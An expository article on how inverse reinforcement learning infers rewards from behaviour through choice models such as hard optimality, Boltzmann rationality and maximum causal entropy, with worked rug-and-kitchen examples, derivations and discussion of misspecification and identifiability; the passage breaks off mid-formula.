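# Human choice models for reward inference: Boltzmann rationality and its alternatives

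## How a choice model turns behaviour into a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning for inferring what people want from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a score for outcomes and searches for behaviour that earns a high score, whereas IRL starts with the behaviour and searches for the score. It is useful for tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to specify, such as driving a car or clearing a table. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, believe the largest application so far is at Google Maps, where engineers used 110 million trips to fit a function with 360 million parameters for how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on this function improved global route quality by 16 to 24%. Economists have worked on nearly the same problem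 since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice.

Behaviour alone does not show what a person wants. Someone who walks round a rug to reach the kitchen may want to keep the rug clean, or may have gone the long way without thinking. To infer what they want from the walk, we need an assumption about how wants produce actions. This assumption is called the choice model, and it gives the probability of each action or path for a given set of wants. We can draw different conclusions from the same walk if we use a different choice model.

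### The setting

Most work on IRL describes the person's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action), a reward, and a discount rate $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. For a driver, the states are the car's possible positions and headings, the actions are movements of the wheel and pedals, and the transition probabilities describe how the car responds. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

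A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as one walk from the front door to the kitchen. Features are measurable properties of a trajectory, such as the number of steps on the rug. A reward function scores trajectories by how much the person wants them. For example, it might give 10 points for reaching the kitchen and subtract 2 for each step on the rug. Its unknown parameters are written $\theta$, which here would be the pair (10, −2). Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use a similar example, a small grid with a rug, where the three weights to infer are for staying off the rug, not getting dirty and reaching the goal. In larger systems, $\theta$ can be the weights of a neural network.

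### From a walk to a posterior

The inference has three steps. First, assume a choice model $p(\xi \mid \theta)$, the probability of trajectory $\xi$ for a person whose reward parameters are $\theta$. Second, observe what the person does. Third, turn the model round. Read as a function of $\theta$ with the behaviour held fixed, $p(\xi \mid \theta)$ is the likelihood, and Bayes' rule combines it with a prior $p(\theta)$ to give a posterior, the probability of each candidate reward after the observation:

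$$p(\theta \mid \xi) = \frac{p(\xi \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} p(\xi \mid \theta')\,p(\theta')}$$

Suppose the person minds stepping on the rug under candidate reward $\theta_A$ but not under $\theta_B$. Both candidates start with a probability of 0.5, and the choice model gives a probability of 0.8 for going round the rug under $\theta_A$ and 0.3 under $\theta_B$. If the person goes round, the posterior for $\theta_A$ is 0.8 × 0.5 divided by (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5), or about 0.73. A second walk round the rug raises it to 0.88. If the person cuts across on the third walk, which has probability 0.2 under $\theta_A$ and 0.7 under $\theta_B$, the posterior falls to 0.67.

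The posterior depends on the choice model, even when the person and the three walks stay the same. If the model instead describes someone much less consistent, who goes round with probability 0.55 under $\theta_A$ and 0.45 under $\theta_B$, the posterior for $\theta_A$ is 0.55, hardly more than the prior.

Many systems skip the posterior and report only the $\theta$ with the highest likelihood. In the first version of the example that is $\theta_A$, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 is greater than 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063. For a long trajectory, the likelihood is the product of the choice probabilities at each step and the transition probabilities. If the transition probabilities do not depend on $\theta$, they cancel, and the system only has to maximise the sum of $\log p(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)$ over the observed states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified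 Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) maximises the likelihood because this scales to large problems better than computing a full posterior. It still takes a lot of computation, because finding the choice probabilities for each candidate $\theta$ usually requires solving the whole planning problem that a person with that reward would face.

### Two uses of one model

A choice model can be used to predict behaviour when the reward is known. For example, an experimenter who pays people by the point knows roughly what they want, and can use the model to calculate the probability of each choice. The model can also be used to infer the reward when only the behaviour is known, as in the rug example. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) make a related distinction between two motives for IRL. Someone who wants to learn a person's preferences cares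 mainly that the learned reward matches that person's real intentions, while someone who wants a machine to imitate the person can accept a mismatch as long as the imitation works.

A choice model that predicts behaviour well can still lead to the wrong reward. If the model is wrong in some respect, the fitting procedure can often adjust the reward parameters $\theta$ until the predictions are accurate anyway, which puts the error into the inferred reward.

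The mildest case concerns how consistently people follow their reward, which Boltzmann rationality, the usual choice model, represents with a rationality parameter $\beta$. Suppose the system assumes $\beta = 1$ but the person acts with $\beta = 2$. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this case for maximum causal entropy, a closely related model. Choice probabilities in that model depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the reward parameters $\theta$, so the inferred reward is twice the true one. The system still predicts choices perfectly and ranks outcomes correctly, but it gets the strength of the person's preferences wrong, which may or may not matter.

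Rawat and Rust point out that one can always set the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. Under maximum causal entropy, this reward reproduces the behaviour exactly, though it is not the true reward. This works for any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring, including behaviour full of mistakes. A good fit can therefore count as evidence for the choice model only if something restricts the reward, such as a short list of features.

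In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans give two cases that lie between these extremes. In the first, a person spends 99 days on a boring task in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the actions correctly. A system with the right goal could in principle reach 100%, but small errors in how it models the person's planning might pull it below 99%, and selecting for predictive accuracy would then favour the wrong reward. One objection is that richer data would separate the two, since people who study for an exam study differently from people who enjoy studying for its own sake. Steinhardt and Evans accept this but point out that language models built on simple word sequences long predicted better than ones built on grammatical structure. This is an analogy, not a result about IRL, but it gives a reason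 not to assume that the truer model will predict better.

The second case is a simulation in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work and does it on the last one. The program fixes the cost of the work at 1 and infers how much she values having it done. If the choice model assumes Alice is optimal apart from random noise, then after six days of waiting almost all the posterior probability is on values below the cost of the work. Such a low value explains her waiting very well but is false. When she finally does the work, the estimate jumps back to about where it began, because under this model only heavy noise can explain the whole sequence. A second choice model allows for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give immediate costs too much weight, and its posterior never concentrates on values that low.

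A choice model also makes assumptions about what the person knew and could do, and these can be wrong even if its formula for weighing options is right. Steinhardt and Evans note that if someone walks to a café that has already closed, a model that assumes the person had full knowledge will infer that they like walking. The same problem arises with medical data. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) observe that records may lack something the original decision-maker could see, so that a nearly optimal decision looks poor and the learned reward is misleading. Their method searches for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal. People also improve over time, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier attempts to model human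 suboptimality treat the person's way of choosing as fixed.

### When the data cannot decide

Even if the choice model is exactly right and the data are unlimited, several reward functions may explain the same behaviour equally well. This is called partial identifiability, and more observations of the same kind cannot resolve it.

Suppose a commuter can stay at home or take a bus, and every bus goes to the office. One reward function gives 10 points for arriving at the office, and another gives 10 points only for boarding the bus. If we ignore discounting, taking the bus is worth 10 and staying at home 0 under both, so any choice model based on total reward predicts the same choice probabilities with either function. Even years of observed commuting would not distinguish them. If the company then reroutes one of the buses to a depot, the second function still gives 10 points for boarding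 it, so a machine acting on that function could end up at the depot.

On the trips that actually occur, the second reward differs from the first by potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for going from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Potential shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every environment if it is applied to every possible transition. The problem with the bus arises from a transition that never occurred in the data, so its reward could take any value. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) catalogue such ambiguities for the main choice models and sources of data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They add that an ambiguity is harmless if every compatible reward leads to the same result in the intended use. Either reward is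 therefore adequate for running the present bus service.

The problem is common because a reward that depends on state and action has more unknown values than behaviour can determine. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward has 400 values, but behaviour supplies only 300 free choice probabilities, since the four in each state must sum to one. Economists often close the gap by fixing one reward in each state; *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) mentions setting the reward for an outside option, such as not buying, to zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if the fixed value is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong too, even if the model fits the behaviour perfectly. Observing the same person in two environments is a sounder remedy where it is practical. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that this determines the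 reward up to a constant, provided the two environments' transition probabilities differ enough.

A choice model is misspecified when it does not match how the person really chooses. Misspecification can rule out the true reward function, unlike partial identifiability, which leaves it among a set of candidates.

### Keeping score

Prediction is usually tested by fitting the model on some of the choices and scoring it on the rest, so that memorising the choices it was fitted on doesn't raise its score. The score is the average log-likelihood, which is the mean logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person did. Suppose that on ten new walks the person goes round the rug seven times. A model that gives going round a probability of 0.8 scores −0.639 per walk, slightly better than the −0.693 it would score by giving 0.5 to each option. Rawat and Rust report that in an early study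 of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, a maximum-entropy model correctly predicted nearly 80% of held-out paths. This measure is cruder because it doesn't count how much probability the model gave to the paths it missed.

If the person's true choice probabilities are known, one can measure the distance to the model directly. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's distribution $p$ to the model's distribution $q$ is

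$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two agree and infinite when the model rules out something the person sometimes does. If the person goes round the rug 70% of the time in the long run, the divergence is 0.028 for the model above and 0.082 for the coin. The difference of 0.054 equals the difference between their log-likelihoods, and in general the two measures rank models alike once there are enough data. Hong and colleagues average the divergence over the states that the person visits. In their human experiment, a simulated moon landing, they did not know the true probabilities, so they trained a program to imitate the pooled attempts of 10 people and used that as the human.

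If the held-out choices come from the same situation as the rest, neither score detects an error that the reward has absorbed. To score an inferred reward, we have to compare it with the true one. The simplest measure is the squared distance between the two sets of parameters. Hong and colleagues use it but acknowledge its limits, since a reward and twice that reward are far apart on this measure yet lead to the same behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) proposes a better distance, called EPIC. As *STARC* (2023) explains, EPIC first replaces each reward with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping, then rescales the results and compares them. Rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling therefore have distance zero. In the experiments of *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, the EPIC distance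 to the true reward predicted how well behaviour trained on the learned reward would do, even in environments not used for learning.

The more common test is to compute the best behaviour for the inferred reward in a new environment and score that behaviour by the true reward. This test is closest to the purpose of inferring a reward, since anyone who only needed to repeat old behaviour in the old environment could copy it. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose reward is inferred from city data and mixes up the drivers' preferences with the way city traffic moves. The car may do well in the city and fail on country roads. But how informative the test is depends on the environment chosen. Hong and colleagues note that for a small disagreement between two rewards there are environments that magnify it, so a good result in one new environment doesn't guarantee a good result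 in another.

Both tests require the true reward, which nobody knows for people going about their lives. Researchers therefore simulate the person or assign the goal. In the landing game, for example, players had to reach a pad, and the program then tried to infer the pad's position.

### Five choice models

Skalse and Abate name three choice models as the most common in IRL. Under hard optimality, the person always takes a best option. Under Boltzmann rationality, better options are exponentially more likely, but worse ones remain possible. Under maximum causal entropy, the person maximises expected reward plus a bonus for randomness at each step, without knowing how future chance events will turn out. Two other models are cumulative prospect theory (CPT) and LESS (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections). CPT comes from the study of decisions under risk and assumes that people distort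 both the value of outcomes and their probabilities. LESS modifies Boltzmann rationality by reducing the weight of any trajectory with many near-duplicates, so that having ten almost identical paths to the left of a table and only one to the right does not make going left far more likely.

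## Perfect optimality and Boltzmann rationality

Hard optimality is the simplest of these models, and IRL began with it. It assumes that the option a person chooses scores at least as high as every option they passed up. If someone walks around the rug when they could have crossed it, we can discard every reward function that scores crossing higher.

### The inequalities behind an optimal policy

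*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. A policy is a rule that fixes the action in each state. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) restates the result for rewards that depend only on the state. The reward is then a vector $R$ with one number per state, and these numbers are the parameters $\theta$.

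Number the actions so that action 1 is whatever the person does in each state. Let $P_1$ and $P_j$ be the matrices of transition probabilities for action 1 and for some other action $j$. Someone who always follows the policy collects a total discounted reward of $V = R + \gamma P_1 V$, which gives $V = (I - \gamma P_1)^{-1}R$. The policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it pays, so $P_1 V \ge P_j V$ in every state. Substituting for $V$ gives

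$$(P_1 - P_j)(I - \gamma P_1)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other action } j.$$

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $n(k-1)$ of these inequalities, all linear in $R$. The rewards that satisfy all of them form the feasible reward set.

Suppose a person in a flat with a hall and a kitchen has two actions, heading for the kitchen and heading for the hall. Both actions are available in either room, and heading for the room they are already in means staying there. If the person always heads for the kitchen, the inequalities all reduce to $R_{\text{kitchen}} \ge R_{\text{hall}}$. The person may prefer the kitchen slightly or enormously, or have no preference, because the inequality allows equality. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) points out that every policy is optimal for a reward of zero everywhere, so the all-zero reward is always a solution. So is any other reward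 that is the same in every state.

To pick one reward from the set, Ng and Russell proposed the one that separates the observed policy most clearly from its rivals. This is the maximum-margin rule, and a standard linear programme can solve it:

$$\max_R \;\sum_s \min_{j \ne 1} \big[(P_1 - P_j)(I - \gamma P_1)^{-1}R\big]_s - c\,\|R\|_1 \quad \text{with } |R_s| \le R_{\max},$$

subject to the inequalities above. The first term is the margin, the amount by which the observed action beats the next best one, summed over states. The bound $R_{\max}$ stops the margin from growing for ever, and the penalty $c$ on the sum of absolute rewards favours functions that are zero in most states.

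In the flat, with a bound of 10, the rule assigns the kitchen a reward of 10 and the hall −10 if $c$ is below 2, and assigns both rooms zero if $c$ is above 2. The person's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the strength of the inferred preference comes entirely from settings the analyst chose.

When only some trajectories are available, the same idea can be applied iteratively, as The Gradient describes. The algorithm represents the reward as a weighted sum of features. It then repeatedly finds weights that make the expert's trajectories score as far as possible above those of its candidate policies, computes the best policy for these weights, and adds that policy to the candidates.

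Komanduru and Honorio exclude the all-zero reward by requiring each inequality to hold with a margin of at least 1, then minimising the sum of absolute rewards. They also consider estimated transition probabilities, for which the number of observed transitions that guarantees a correct answer grows roughly as $n^2 \log(nk)$ divided by the square of the margin by which the policy is optimal. If that margin is zero, no finite sample is enough, because the smallest estimation error can leave the inequalities with no useful solution. Inference that assumes perfect optimality can therefore be fragile even when the person never errs.

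### One slip

Suppose we watch a person make 100 moves in the flat. In 99 of them, they head for the kitchen. In the other, they leave the kitchen for the hall, perhaps because they took the wrong door. Under hard optimality, the 99 moves imply that the kitchen is at least as good as the hall, and the single move implies that the hall is at least as good as the kitchen. Both can be true only if the rooms are equally good, so any reward that makes one room even slightly better than the other gives the data a likelihood of zero.

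Only flat rewards remain possible. If the person breaks ties by tossing a coin, the 100 moves have probability $0.5^{100}$ under a flat reward, which is tiny but greater than zero. Bayes' rule then puts the entire posterior on flat rewards, which implies with certainty that someone who chose the kitchen 99 times out of 100 doesn't care where they are. If the prior excludes flat rewards, the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero and the posterior is undefined.

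Rawat and Rust describe the same problem for data on many people. Different people in the same observed state typically make different choices, which a model with one best action per state cannot explain. Jeon and colleagues note that early work kept the inequalities but added a penalty for violating them. This produces an answer for inconsistent data, but the penalty is part of the algorithm, not a claim about how people err. According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell named suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later research.

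### Feasible rewards without an optimal demonstrator

One way to keep the feasible-set approach is to loosen the inequalities. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for several imperfect demonstrators at once. Each demonstrator $i$ comes with a declared bound $\varepsilon_i$ on how far they fall short of the best possible total reward. Let $d_i$ record how often demonstrator $i$ takes each action in each state, counting later visits for less, and let $R$ now have one entry for each pair of state and action. A reward is feasible if

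$$\max_d R^\top d - R^\top d_i \le \varepsilon_i \quad \text{for every demonstrator } i,$$

where the maximum runs over everything a person could do in that environment. A bound of 0.1 means nothing until the scale of the reward is fixed, so the method requires rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one.

If the declared bounds are correct, the true reward always stays in the set, and each new demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove two results about how close the set comes to the one an optimal demonstrator would have given. The first applies when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves nearly optimally. The second applies even if no demonstrator is good, provided that together they cover enough of the task. Someone who knows a single shortcut and does everything else badly can still help, because any reward that made the shortcut seriously wasteful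 would push their shortfall above the declared bound.

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that act as shortcuts. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy when both were scored by the inferred reward, so zero is ideal. In the harder version, each simulated demonstrator knew only one portal. Going from 1 demonstrator to 20 reduced the shortfall from 0.389 to 0.043, whereas a maximum-entropy baseline barely changed, going from 0.564 to 0.550. When each added demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so that the twentieth was optimal, the new method reached 0.002 and the baseline 0.330. Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model to judge answers to arithmetic problems, using five demonstrators who could each use one of five tools. The trained model ranked the optimal answer above a nearly optimal one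 70% of the time on average, against 32% for the baseline, which is worse than guessing.

These demonstrators made systematic errors. Someone who doesn't know about a portal never uses it, and a model that attributes all deviations to random noise infers that the portal is not worth using. The experiments are good evidence that such models fail when people share blind spots, but they don't show how the two approaches compare when people are merely careless. The baseline also used a fixed rationality parameter of 1 for everyone.

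The new method also has drawbacks. Someone has to supply the bounds, and when they are unknown, Kim and colleagues treat them as settings to tune. A constant reward remains feasible, so the method needs another rule to pick a useful reward. It chooses the one under which the demonstrators outperform a known poor policy by the most, which is again the maximum-margin idea. Because the method doesn't assign probabilities to actions, it cannot predict how often a person will take a given action.

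### Three derivations of Boltzmann rationality

Boltzmann rationality replaces the inequalities with probabilities. For an option $x$ from a set of options $C$, with reward $r(x)$ under the parameters $\theta$,

$$P(x \mid C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(x))}{\sum_{y \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(y))}.$$

Machine-learning papers often call this formula the softmax, and economists call it the multinomial logit. The options can be whole trajectories or single actions scored by their long-run value, and these two versions are slightly different models. Jeon and colleagues note that the formula is widespread in psychology, economics and AI. Researchers have derived it from quite different assumptions, which imply different things about the person choosing.

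In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed his choice axiom, which describes how choice probabilities change with the menu of available options. If no option has probability zero, the axiom implies that the ratio of two options' probabilities is the same on every menu that contains both, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). For example, if someone chooses tea three times as often as coffee when those are the only drinks, they must still do so when juice is available, though they may choose both less often.

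IIA lets us give each option a single positive number $v(x)$, its desirability, such that

$$P(x \mid C) = \frac{v(x)}{\sum_{y \in C} v(y)}.$$

To see why, let $v(x)$ be the odds of choosing $x$ over a fixed reference option. Under IIA, these odds are the same on every menu. The choice probabilities on each menu sum to one, so the odds determine them.

The axiom does not specify how desirability depends on reward. Boltzmann rationality assumes that $v(x) = \exp(\beta\, r(x))$. We can defend this by requiring that adding the same amount to every reward leaves choices unchanged. The ratio $v(x)/v(y)$ can then depend only on the difference $r(x) - r(y)$, and the exponential is the only continuous function of reward with this property.

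This derivation assumes that people compare two options without regard to the other options available (IIA), and that they respond to absolute differences in reward. The first assumption fails when a duplicate of one option is added, which is the problem LESS addresses. The second is doubtful because someone may well be more consistent when choosing between prizes of 1 and 2 than between 101 and 102, though the difference is the same. The axiom also doesn't explain why people are inconsistent.

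**From hidden tastes.** The economist Daniel McFadden's 1973 work, which Rawat and Rust present along with its extension to sequences of choices, gives a reason for the apparent randomness of human choices. The person takes the option with the highest $r(x) + \eta(x)$, where $\eta(x)$ is a mood, taste or circumstance that the observer cannot see. Every choice is optimal from the person's own point of view and looks random only to the observer.

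Suppose the hidden parts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with scale $\sigma$, for which the probability of a value below $\eta$ is $\exp(-e^{-\eta/\sigma})$. Option $x$ wins with hidden part $\eta$ if the hidden part of every other option $y$ is below $\eta + r(x) - r(y)$. Multiplying these probabilities, averaging over $\eta$ and substituting $u = e^{-\eta/\sigma}$ gives

$$P(x \mid C) = \int_0^\infty \exp\Big(-u \sum_{y \in C} e^{(r(y) - r(x))/\sigma}\Big)\,du = \frac{e^{r(x)/\sigma}}{\sum_{y \in C} e^{r(y)/\sigma}}.$$

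This is Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1/\sigma$, so a large $\beta$ means that little is hidden from the observer.

The independence assumption is strong, since a mood that favours one bus route presumably favours a similar route too. The choice of the Gumbel distribution is also a strong assumption. Rawat and Rust call it restrictive and say it is used because it saves computation. Normally distributed noise would be just as natural, but it gives no closed-form formula.

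If the hidden part is a real want, an observer who treats it as error will serve the person badly. Suppose someone orders tea four times in five and coffee otherwise. A helpful machine should always bring tea if the coffee orders are mistakes, but it should ask if they reflect a mood it cannot see. The choice probabilities are the same in both cases, so the machine cannot tell from them which explanation is right. Rawat and Rust also cite Matějka and McKay (2015), who derive the softmax for a single decision from the effort of learning about the options. In their model, the person errs only because learning more would not have been worth the effort.

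Jeon and colleagues start from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning that they settle for something good enough. They model this as an average reward that is $\varepsilon$ below the maximum. Many distributions over the options have that average, and Jeon and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, $-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. They reason that any other distribution would add information that we don't have.

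To find it, attach a multiplier $\beta$ to the condition on the average reward and another, $\mu$, to the condition that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each $p(x)$ to zero gives

$$-\log p(x) - 1 + \beta\, r(x) + \mu = 0,$$

so $p(x)$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta\, r(x))$. Each shortfall $\varepsilon$ corresponds to exactly one $\beta$. No shortfall corresponds to infinite $\beta$, the shortfall of purely random choice to $\beta = 0$, and anything worse to a negative $\beta$, which describes someone who tends to pick bad options.

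Jeon and colleagues conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent. This holds if a person's choices only have to be good enough on average, but Simon's satisficer applies the threshold to each option. Suppose three options are worth 10, 9 and 0, and anything above 8 is good enough. A person who takes the first acceptable option they find never takes the one worth 0 and may take the other two equally often. No value of $\beta$ gives that pattern. The entropy step is also a modelling rule rather than a fact about people. Kim and colleagues ask for a bound of the same kind as the shortfall $\varepsilon$, but they make no assumption about how the errors are distributed.

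### What β does

Suppose there are three ways to the kitchen. Going round the rug is worth 3, clipping its corner 2 and walking straight across 0.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 2 | β = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round the rug (3) | 0.547 | 0.879 | 1 |
| Over the corner (2) | 0.332 | 0.119 | 0 |
| Straight across (0) | 0.122 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Average reward | 2.30 | 2.87 | 3 |

For example, at $\beta = 0.5$ the three exponentials are $e^{1.5} = 4.48$, $e^{1} = 2.72$ and $e^0 = 1$. Dividing each by their sum, 8.20, gives the first column. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, the model becomes hard optimality. Jeon and colleagues use this limit to recover the older inequalities as a special case.

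At $\beta = 0.5$, the person goes round 1.65 times as often as they clip the corner. If a sofa blocks the way straight across, both probabilities rise, to 0.62 and 0.38, but their ratio stays at 1.65, as IIA requires.

The model also predicts that the more reward a mistake loses, the less often people make it. With two options whose rewards differ by $\Delta$, the person picks the worse one with probability $1/(1 + e^{\beta\Delta})$. At $\beta = 2$ this is 12% for a gap of 1 and 0.25% for a gap of 3. Rawat and Rust describe a common rule in reinforcement learning that lacks this property. It takes the best action with a fixed probability and otherwise picks at random, so a disastrous action is as likely as a slightly inferior one.

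Errors that follow this pattern contain information that hard optimality cannot use. Someone who never errs reveals only which option is best. With $\beta = 2$, the log odds are 2 for going round rather than clipping the corner and 6 for going round rather than walking across. The second gap in reward is therefore three times the first, which we can work out from the choice frequencies alone, without knowing $\beta$. The accuracy of this calculation depends on the assumption that errors become exponentially rarer as the loss in reward grows.

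We cannot infer the absolute size of the gaps because, as with maximum causal entropy, only the product of $\beta$ and the reward affects the probabilities. Rewards of 3, 2 and 0 at $\beta = 2$ give the same choice probabilities as rewards of 12, 8 and 0 at $\beta = 0.5$. However many choices we see, we cannot distinguish a person who cares a great deal but chooses carelessly from one who cares less but chooses carefully. Researchers usually fix $\beta$ at 1 or fix the length of the vector $\theta$, then estimate the rest.

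To separate $\beta$ from the scale of the reward, we need something other than choices, such as a reward whose size the experimenter already knows. We can still compare $\beta$ between situations if the reward stays the same. If someone chooses between the same options more consistently in the morning than at night, we can identify the ratio of the two values of $\beta$, but not either value. For the same reason, choices alone cannot show that one person wants something more than another does.

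### Why it became the default

The model's most obvious advantage is that it allows for mistakes. In the flat with the hall and the kitchen, 99 moves to the kitchen and one to the hall no longer rule out every informative reward. Leaving discounting aside, the likelihood is highest when $\beta(R_{\text{kitchen}} - R_{\text{hall}})$ equals $\ln 99$, or about 4.6, which is a strong preference for the kitchen, as common sense would suggest. But if all 100 moves go to the kitchen, the likelihood keeps rising as the reward gap grows, so the method needs a prior or a bound to give a finite answer.

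This tolerance is much greater for small mistakes than for large ones. At $\beta = 2$, cutting across the corner of the rug is about 7 times less likely than going round it, and walking straight across is about 400 times less likely. One distracted walk straight across therefore counts as much against the hypothesis that the person minds the rug as three walks over its corner. The model will lead to wrong inferences about people whose worst errors are unrelated to the stakes, such as someone who misheard an instruction. A lower $\beta$ reduces this problem, but it also weakens the evidence from every careful choice.

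Computation is the next attraction. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(x) = \theta^\top\phi(x)$, the gradient of the log-likelihood for one choice $x^*$ is

$$\beta\Big(\phi(x^*) - \sum_{x \in C} P(x \mid C)\,\phi(x)\Big).$$

This is the difference between the features of what the person chose and the expected features under the model. Fitting moves the weights in this direction until the two match on average, and because the log-likelihood is concave, any local maximum is also a global maximum. In sequential problems, Rawat and Rust note that the Gumbel assumption also gives a closed formula for the expected value of the best option, $\sigma \log \sum_x e^{r(x)/\sigma}$ in the one-step case, which avoids a slow numerical integral in every state. The sum can still be impractical to compute when the options are all possible trajectories, because there are too many to list. Jeon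 and colleagues describe several approximations, including one that samples trajectories and reweights them.

Jeon and colleagues also show that the same formula covers many kinds of evidence besides demonstrations. They treat each piece of human behaviour as a reward-rational choice, an approximately rational choice from a set of options that may be implicit. To apply the formula, one has to specify the options and a grounding function, which maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for.

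| Feedback | Options | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | Itself |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly to follow the push |
| Switching off | Switch off, or do nothing | Stopping there, or finishing the plan |
| Spoken instruction | Everything the person could have said | A random trajectory that fits the words |
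| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | The robot's trajectory, or the one the person expected |
| State of a room | Every state the room could be in | Past behaviour that leads to that state |

With a Boltzmann model, a robot can learn about the reward from an action as simple as a person pressing its off switch. Suppose that continuing the robot's plan is 4 points worse than stopping under one candidate reward and 1 point better under another. With $\beta = 1$, the person presses the switch with probability 0.98 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. If the two candidates were equally probable beforehand, one press raises the probability of the first from 0.5 to 0.79.

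Multiplying the likelihoods then combines different kinds of evidence into one posterior. This treats the pieces as independent given the reward, which Jeon and colleagues point out is wrong when the person can choose what kind of feedback to give. For example, switching a robot off means something different if the person could have nudged it instead. Jeon and colleagues model this decision as another Boltzmann choice, with its own rationality parameter. In a simulated grid with lava, a robot that accounted for the decision ruled out more wrong rewards than one that ignored it. The simulated person followed the same model that the robot assumed, so the result shows the potential gain if people behave this way but doesn't test whether they do.

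The framework applies broadly only if the analyst specifies the person's options correctly. This is easy for a comparison, because the experimenter chooses the options. For most other behaviour the analyst has to guess them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to worse inference. Suppose a chair blocks the way round a rug, so the best remaining route is to clip the corner. With $\beta = 2$, the person does this 98% of the time. A system that doesn't account for the chair predicts that someone who preferred to go round would clip the corner only 12% of the time. After a few such walks, it will infer that the person likes walking on the corner of the rug.

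## Maximum entropy and maximum causal entropy

Boltzmann rationality is one formula when a person makes a single choice from a menu. But a person walking to the kitchen makes a series of choices, each affecting which ones come later. Researchers have applied the exponential rule to such sequences in three ways, and papers often use the names "Boltzmann" and "maximum entropy" for any of them. The three models can give quite different probabilities for the behavior of the same person with the same reward.

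### Three formulas for a sequence of choices

The most direct extension, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treats each whole trajectory as one option. Its probability grows exponentially with its total reward $R(\xi)$. If chance affects what happens, the formula also includes the transition probabilities:

$$P(\xi \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{\beta R(\xi)} \prod_t p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

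where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is trajectory softmax.

The second model works action by action. Rawat and Rust trace it to Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total reward a person can expect if they take action $a$ now and act perfectly from then on. The person chooses each action with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}, \qquad Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

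Bayesian IRL combines this likelihood with a prior over reward functions and draws samples from the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir also showed that Ng and Russell's maximum-margin reward is the most probable reward under a prior favouring reward functions that are mostly zero. Sampling keeps every reward that fits the behaviour, but Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that it is hard to scale and that researchers had so far demonstrated it only in fairly simple environments.

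The third model is maximum causal entropy, from Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. It replaces $Q^*$ with a soft Q-value, which takes into account that later choices will be random too:

$$Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\text{soft}}(s'),$$
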